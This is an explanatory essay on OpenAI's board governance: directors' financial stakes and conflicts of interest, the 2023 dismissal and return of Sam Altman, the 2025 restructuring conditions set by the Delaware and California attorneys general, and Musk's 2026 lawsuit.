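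The board then had eight members, three of whom worked for OpenAI. If all three had held stakes, the other five would have decided on any payout, and three of those five could have approved it.

OpenAI's rule required someone to decide when a director with a financial stake should abstain, and the announcement didn't specify who. Anthropic avoids that decision by barring all its trustees from owning its shares. The decision is easy when the vote is about a payout to investors. But releasing a product or dismissing the chief executive can also set investors' interests against the mission, so a strict reading of OpenAI's rule would have kept directors with stakes out of most of the important votes.

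The rule covered only stakes in OpenAI's own commercial arm, so a director could still own part of a rival or a supplier. The announcement also left unclear whether a stake held by a director's charity counted as the director's own. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on the board while his charitable foundation was an investor in the commercial arm.

### Directors who left over possible conflicts

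Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, left the board in February 2018, before it limited its members' financial stakes. OpenAI said at the time that his departure would remove a potential conflict, because his car company, Tesla, was doing more work on AI. A year later Musk added that Tesla had been competing for some of the same staff and that he had disagreed with some of the OpenAI team's plans.

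Altman gave a less polite explanation of Musk's departure in May 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports Altman's testimony that Musk left after the other founders rejected his bid for control. Altman also said Musk had "lost confidence" in OpenAI. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes an email shown in court in which Musk doubted that OpenAI would ever be a "serious counterweight" to Google's DeepMind.

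The two explanations are compatible. Tesla's interest in AI gave Musk a real conflict, whatever his other reasons for leaving, but a conflict of interest is also a convenient public reason to leave after a quarrel.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy left in 2021 because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic. Hoffman left in March 2023, saying he wanted to avoid conflicts with AI companies backed by his venture capital firm, Greylock. He had also co-founded a rival developer, Inflection AI. In November 2023, Semafor reported that Altman had wanted him to leave because of Inflection, and that Hoffman had privately been unhappy about it.

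Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's company Neuralink, left the board in the same month. Wang (2026) identifies her in *Musk v. Altman live updates* as the mother of some of Musk's children. OpenAI's limit on financial stakes did not cover a tie like this, which could matter more than a shareholding when Musk was about to start a competing company.

A third director, the former congressman Will Hurd, left in 2023 to run for president. Removing conflicts had helped shrink the board from nine members to six, and *The New York Times* reported that the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. The smaller board needed only four votes to dismiss Altman, rather than five.

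### Who held stakes in November 2023?

| Director | Main role | Stake in OpenAI | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | No direct equity, but an indirect interest in dispute | Returned to the job, and to the board in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | Yes | Returned to the company, but not the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Yes | Left the board |
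| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | None | Stayed on the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | None | Left the board |
| Helen Toner | Researcher at Georgetown University | None | Left the board |

Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner voted to dismiss Altman. In its statement that day, OpenAI (2023) repeated that its independent directors held no equity, which was true of D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. Sutskever testified in 2026 that his stake was worth roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). A letter to Altman from the House Oversight Committee (2026) cites a Reuters report that Brockman's stake was worth nearly $30 billion. OpenAI's valuation in late 2023 was about a tenth of its 2026 level, so both stakes were probably worth much less then, but still a great deal of money.

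Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that he owned no equity in OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice reports that Musk's lawyer challenged him at the trial for not mentioning an indirect interest. If Altman still had that interest in November and indirect interests counted under the 2019 rule, three of the six directors held stakes, and the board would have been breaking its own rule that only a minority could.

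The other directors had no equity, but they could still have other business interests. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran Poe, a service that offered chatbots from several developers, and OpenAI had announced a competing product less than two weeks before the dismissal. Some people speculated that this had influenced his vote, but there is no evidence that it did.

### Why did the board dismiss Altman?

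The board said in its statement that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications" with it, and that this had made it harder for the directors to do their job. The statement gave no examples, but former directors have since supplied several, some under oath.

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). In a 2024 podcast, she said Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said he had tried to get her off the board after she co-wrote a paper that compared OpenAI's caution unfavourably with Anthropic's.

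One of Toner's examples was a conflict of interest. She said Altman had not told the board that he legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invested in other companies. OpenAI replied that this was a temporary arrangement that gave him no financial interest, and it changed the fund's ownership in 2024. Even if Altman could not profit from the fund, directors who had to judge his deals needed to know that he controlled it.

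According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley testified that she had believed OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but only if its leaders kept the board informed. By late 2023, she said, the directors doubted that they could trust what Altman told them. Altman testified that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about "the misunderstandings".

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the cause was a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board, not concern about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. The loss of trust was still relevant to safety, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about a model's dangers and can't oversee safety if they don't believe him.

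### Four days in November

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 November | The board dismisses Altman and makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman loses his board seat and quits |
| 19 November | The board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch |
| 20 November | Microsoft announces that it is hiring Altman and Brockman. Most of OpenAI's employees demand that the board resign |
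| 21 November | OpenAI agrees to take Altman back under a new board |

According to a count that Search Engine Journal reproduced, 701 of 778 employees wanted the board to resign. They threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he also voted to reinstate Altman.

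Many of those employees had money at stake because they were about to sell some of their shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The dismissal put that deal in doubt, as *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported at the time. *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* (Heeter and Clark) put the planned purchase at up to $1 billion of stock, or possibly more. If employees had sold all of it, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average, but some sellers might have been investors, and long-serving staff would have received far more than recent recruits.

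Heeter and Clark also reported that the sale was back on track as soon as Altman returned. Employees may have wanted him back for reasons other than money. They had been told almost nothing about why the board had removed him, many liked him, and they could reasonably fear that OpenAI would collapse. But their financial interests also favored his return, and nobody had given them a reason to support the directors.

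Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat or vote on the board. Its power came from being able to hire everyone at OpenAI. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, testified that he had offered to set up an AI project for Altman, Brockman and any staff who left, to prevent what Luciano-Adams called the "wholesale implosion" of OpenAI. That offer made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could have new jobs within days.

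The directors also lost the support of the executives they had chosen to run the company. Murati worked to bring Altman back, and Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave evidence of wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI.

The directors still won some concessions. Altman and Brockman had to stay off the new board at first, D'Angelo kept his seat, and the new directors commissioned the outside review. But OpenAI also announced that Microsoft would get a non-voting observer seat on the board, which Microsoft gave up in July 2024.

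### Did the directors lack leverage, or mishandle the dismissal?

Altman has said that the board had the legal power to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure. On this reading, the directors controlled the votes, but other people controlled the staff and computing power that OpenAI needed to function. The 2019 rule kept investors' financial interests from deciding board votes, but it could not limit the influence of employees' financial interests outside the board.

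Toner and McCauley reached a similar conclusion in *The Economist* in May 2024. They argued that AI companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments should regulate the companies. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, replied in the same magazine, rejecting the former directors' claims about what had happened and citing the WilmerHale review.

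The episode is not evidence that the directors needed shares. If Toner had owned 1% of OpenAI, she would still have had one vote and no way to stop the staff from leaving, and she would have stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars by dismissing Altman. Sutskever did own a large stake, and he changed sides within three days. He may have done so because of the money or because the company he had helped to found was falling apart, and a single case isn't enough to tell which.

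The other reading is that the directors handled Altman's dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that they rushed the decision without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They expected the dismissal to calm the company's internal problems and did not foresee that it would destabilise OpenAI. WilmerHale concluded that they were within their rights to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it.

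The review warrants some caution. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had both joined the board through the deal that restored Altman, and OpenAI published only a summary. Still, the summary is not wholly one-sided, since it accepts that the old board's public statement gave its real reasons.

Toner has defended the secrecy by saying that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board if he had known. This is a fair reason for not warning him, but not for the board's silence afterwards. The independent directors had a 52-page memo from Sutskever, based partly on material from Murati, that set out the case against Altman. They could have shown some of it to Shear and Nadella in confidence, and given employees two or three concrete examples. They could also have made sure before the vote that Murati would stand by the decision.

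The dismissal might have failed even with a better process, because the share sale and Microsoft's offer would have been just as attractive. But people with money at stake sometimes accept a loss for a good reason, and OpenAI's directors never gave them one. A majority shareholder can sometimes dismiss a chief executive without giving reasons, but overseers without that leverage, such as OpenAI's directors, depend on other people's cooperation and have to persuade them.

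### The new directors' outside businesses

The new board had more experience of running large organisations. In March 2024 it added Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman, a former president of Sony Entertainment, and Fidji Simo, the chief executive of the delivery company Instacart. It also strengthened its conflict of interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for staff. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

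Successful executives tend to have business interests that overlap with an AI company's. Taylor, who chairs the board, also runs Sierra, a start-up that sells AI customer service agents and uses OpenAI's models. When Sierra launched in February 2024, he said he would recuse himself from OpenAI decisions where the two might conflict. Recusal could work for a contract between the companies, but it is harder for a decision about whether OpenAI should sell its own customer service agents, because such plans affect the whole company's strategy and the board would have to discuss them without its chair.

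Other directors lead companies that might supply OpenAI or buy from it. Adebayo Ogunlesi heads Global Infrastructure Partners, which invests in data centres. Robin Vince runs the bank BNY, which uses OpenAI's technology. BNY could switch suppliers, so Vince's tie is probably minor, much like Harvard's use of Claude. The price and supply of data centres matter much more to OpenAI.

OpenAI regards all of these people as independent. In its tax filing for 2024, it counted eight of its nine voting directors as independent. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of legal experts, nonprofits and former OpenAI employees, objected in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that some of them had relationships with OpenAI through other organisations that could bias their judgment.

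Simo's case resembles Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's move from Anthropic's Trust to Anthropic itself. She joined the board in March 2024 to help oversee Altman, and in 2025 she took a job under him as chief executive of applications. She is no longer a director. Summers left the board in November 2025 for an unrelated reason, after his emails with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein were published.

Altman's own investments have attracted the most criticism. The House Oversight Committee's May 2026 letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that he proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested $375 million in 2021. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value. OpenAI would have bought only about 1.4% of Helion, but the price would have raised the paper value of all existing shares,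 including Altman's, so he could have gained from the deal without owning any shares in OpenAI.

Six Republican state attorneys general also asked the US securities regulator to look into Altman's investments, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO*. These requests rely heavily on press reports and are not findings of wrongdoing. The new board had already set up an audit committee to review conflicts like this one. But the House committee complained that OpenAI had disclosed no details of the audit committee's work, so outsiders can't tell whether that committee has ever turned down a deal.

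### What Delaware and California required

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would have held shares and given money to good causes. Not For Private Gain opposed the plan in *An Open Letter* (2025), arguing that it would remove the safeguards Altman had praised to Congress in 2023, including directors without equity.

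The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had the power to object to its recapitalization. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

OpenAI completed a different restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company, and the two attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions:

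- The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety and security committee belongs to the Foundation and can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board, but may attend the company's board meetings and see its papers.
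- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director must also stay off the company's board.

The agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) adds rules on conflicts of interest. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees and have no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Only independent directors may sit on the audit, pay and nominating committees. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to give up important powers. It must also pay for any experts the state hires to review the change.

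These conditions are stricter than Anthropic's arrangements for safety decisions. Anthropic's directors have to balance safety against profit, while OpenAI's must leave profit out. But Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions where money and mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

The conditions are weaker on independence. The company's board decides which of its members are independent, and the conditions published by the two attorneys general do not repeat the 2019 limit on how many directors may hold stakes. A director with a large shareholding could fail the definition of independence, but only if the other directors thought the shareholding would affect that director's judgment.

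### A foundation that gains when the company does

When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. By May 2026, OpenAI's lawyers put the stake at around $200 billion. A 10% rise in the company's value would give the Foundation about $20 billion more to spend on its causes.

The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards speed when the public might need caution. But the effect of any single delay looks small. A tenfold rise takes average growth of about 16.6% a year. If delaying a model meant a year without growth, the other 14 years would have to average about 17.9%. The Foundation's 26% stake gives it a more immediate reason to care about the share price.

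A bigger problem is that the Foundation's directors mostly oversee themselves. OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap between the boards as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". But if nine people approve a risky plan as company directors, they are unlikely to use their positions at the Foundation to remove themselves for it. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

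Weissman's criticism is a little too strong, because the nonprofit's board did try in 2023. But the attempt failed, and the overlap makes another one less likely.

Not For Private Gain also notes that shareholders can remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any 12 months. This seems a lesser danger because, if the Foundation opposed a removal and still held 26% of the votes, the proposers would need about 90% of the other votes. If they succeeded, the Foundation could appoint the replacement.

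### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Musk's case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit company and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit, according to Michigan Public (2026). A ruling in his favour could have changed OpenAI's governance more than the attorneys general had.

The jury rejected Musk's claims on 18 May after two hours, because he had sued too late. *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial* (Swift and Miller, 2026) reports that the jury found he had known about the alleged conduct before 5 August 2021, more than three years before he filed. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

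The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether the old board was right to dismiss Altman. The trial did produce sworn testimony, including from Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, which is better evidence than anonymous leaks but is not a court finding.

The opinions of David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, need similar care. He testified for Musk that a nonprofit's board should not tolerate a chief executive who releases a model without a safety review and misleads people about it, even if the model turns out to be safe. That standard is sensible, but Musk's lawyers were paying him $1,500 an hour and had asked him to assume that the alleged facts were true.

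### OpenAI's board in late 2026

In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, the former Anthropic trustee, to the Foundation's board. This met the condition for a second Foundation director who does not also serve on the company's board. Christiano sits on the Foundation's safety committee and only observes the company's board. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee and is also a Foundation director who only observes the company's board. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards.

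Christiano's appointment answers much of the complaint that OpenAI's directors lack safety expertise, but he led a research team at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, and the OpenAI Foundation didn't say in its announcement whether he holds any equity from that time. He also advises the US government's centre for testing AI models. In that role, he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations to avoid a conflict, so the government loses his help on the work he knows best.

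| | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Members in November 2026 | 11 | 4, with one seat empty |
| Company directors it chooses | All | Four of seven |
| Its own financial stake | 26% when the restructuring closed, plus a warrant | None |
| May its members own company shares? | No explicit ban in the attorneys general's conditions | No |
| Members who also sit on the company's board | Nine | None |
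| Power to halt a release | Yes, through its safety committee | No, only through the directors it elects |
| Public official who can enforce its purpose | Two attorneys general | None |

The committee that oversees OpenAI has more power than Anthropic's trustees but is much closer to the business. Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and that Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can halt a release, but it has to notice a problem and step in.

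Stopping one model should be easier than dismissing a popular chief executive. Employees would keep their jobs and their leader, and Kolter and Christiano could explain a technical danger to them in terms they would respect. But many employees still own shares, and with OpenAI planning to go public, a long delay could cost them a lot of money. The committee would be wise to write down its reasons before announcing a halt.
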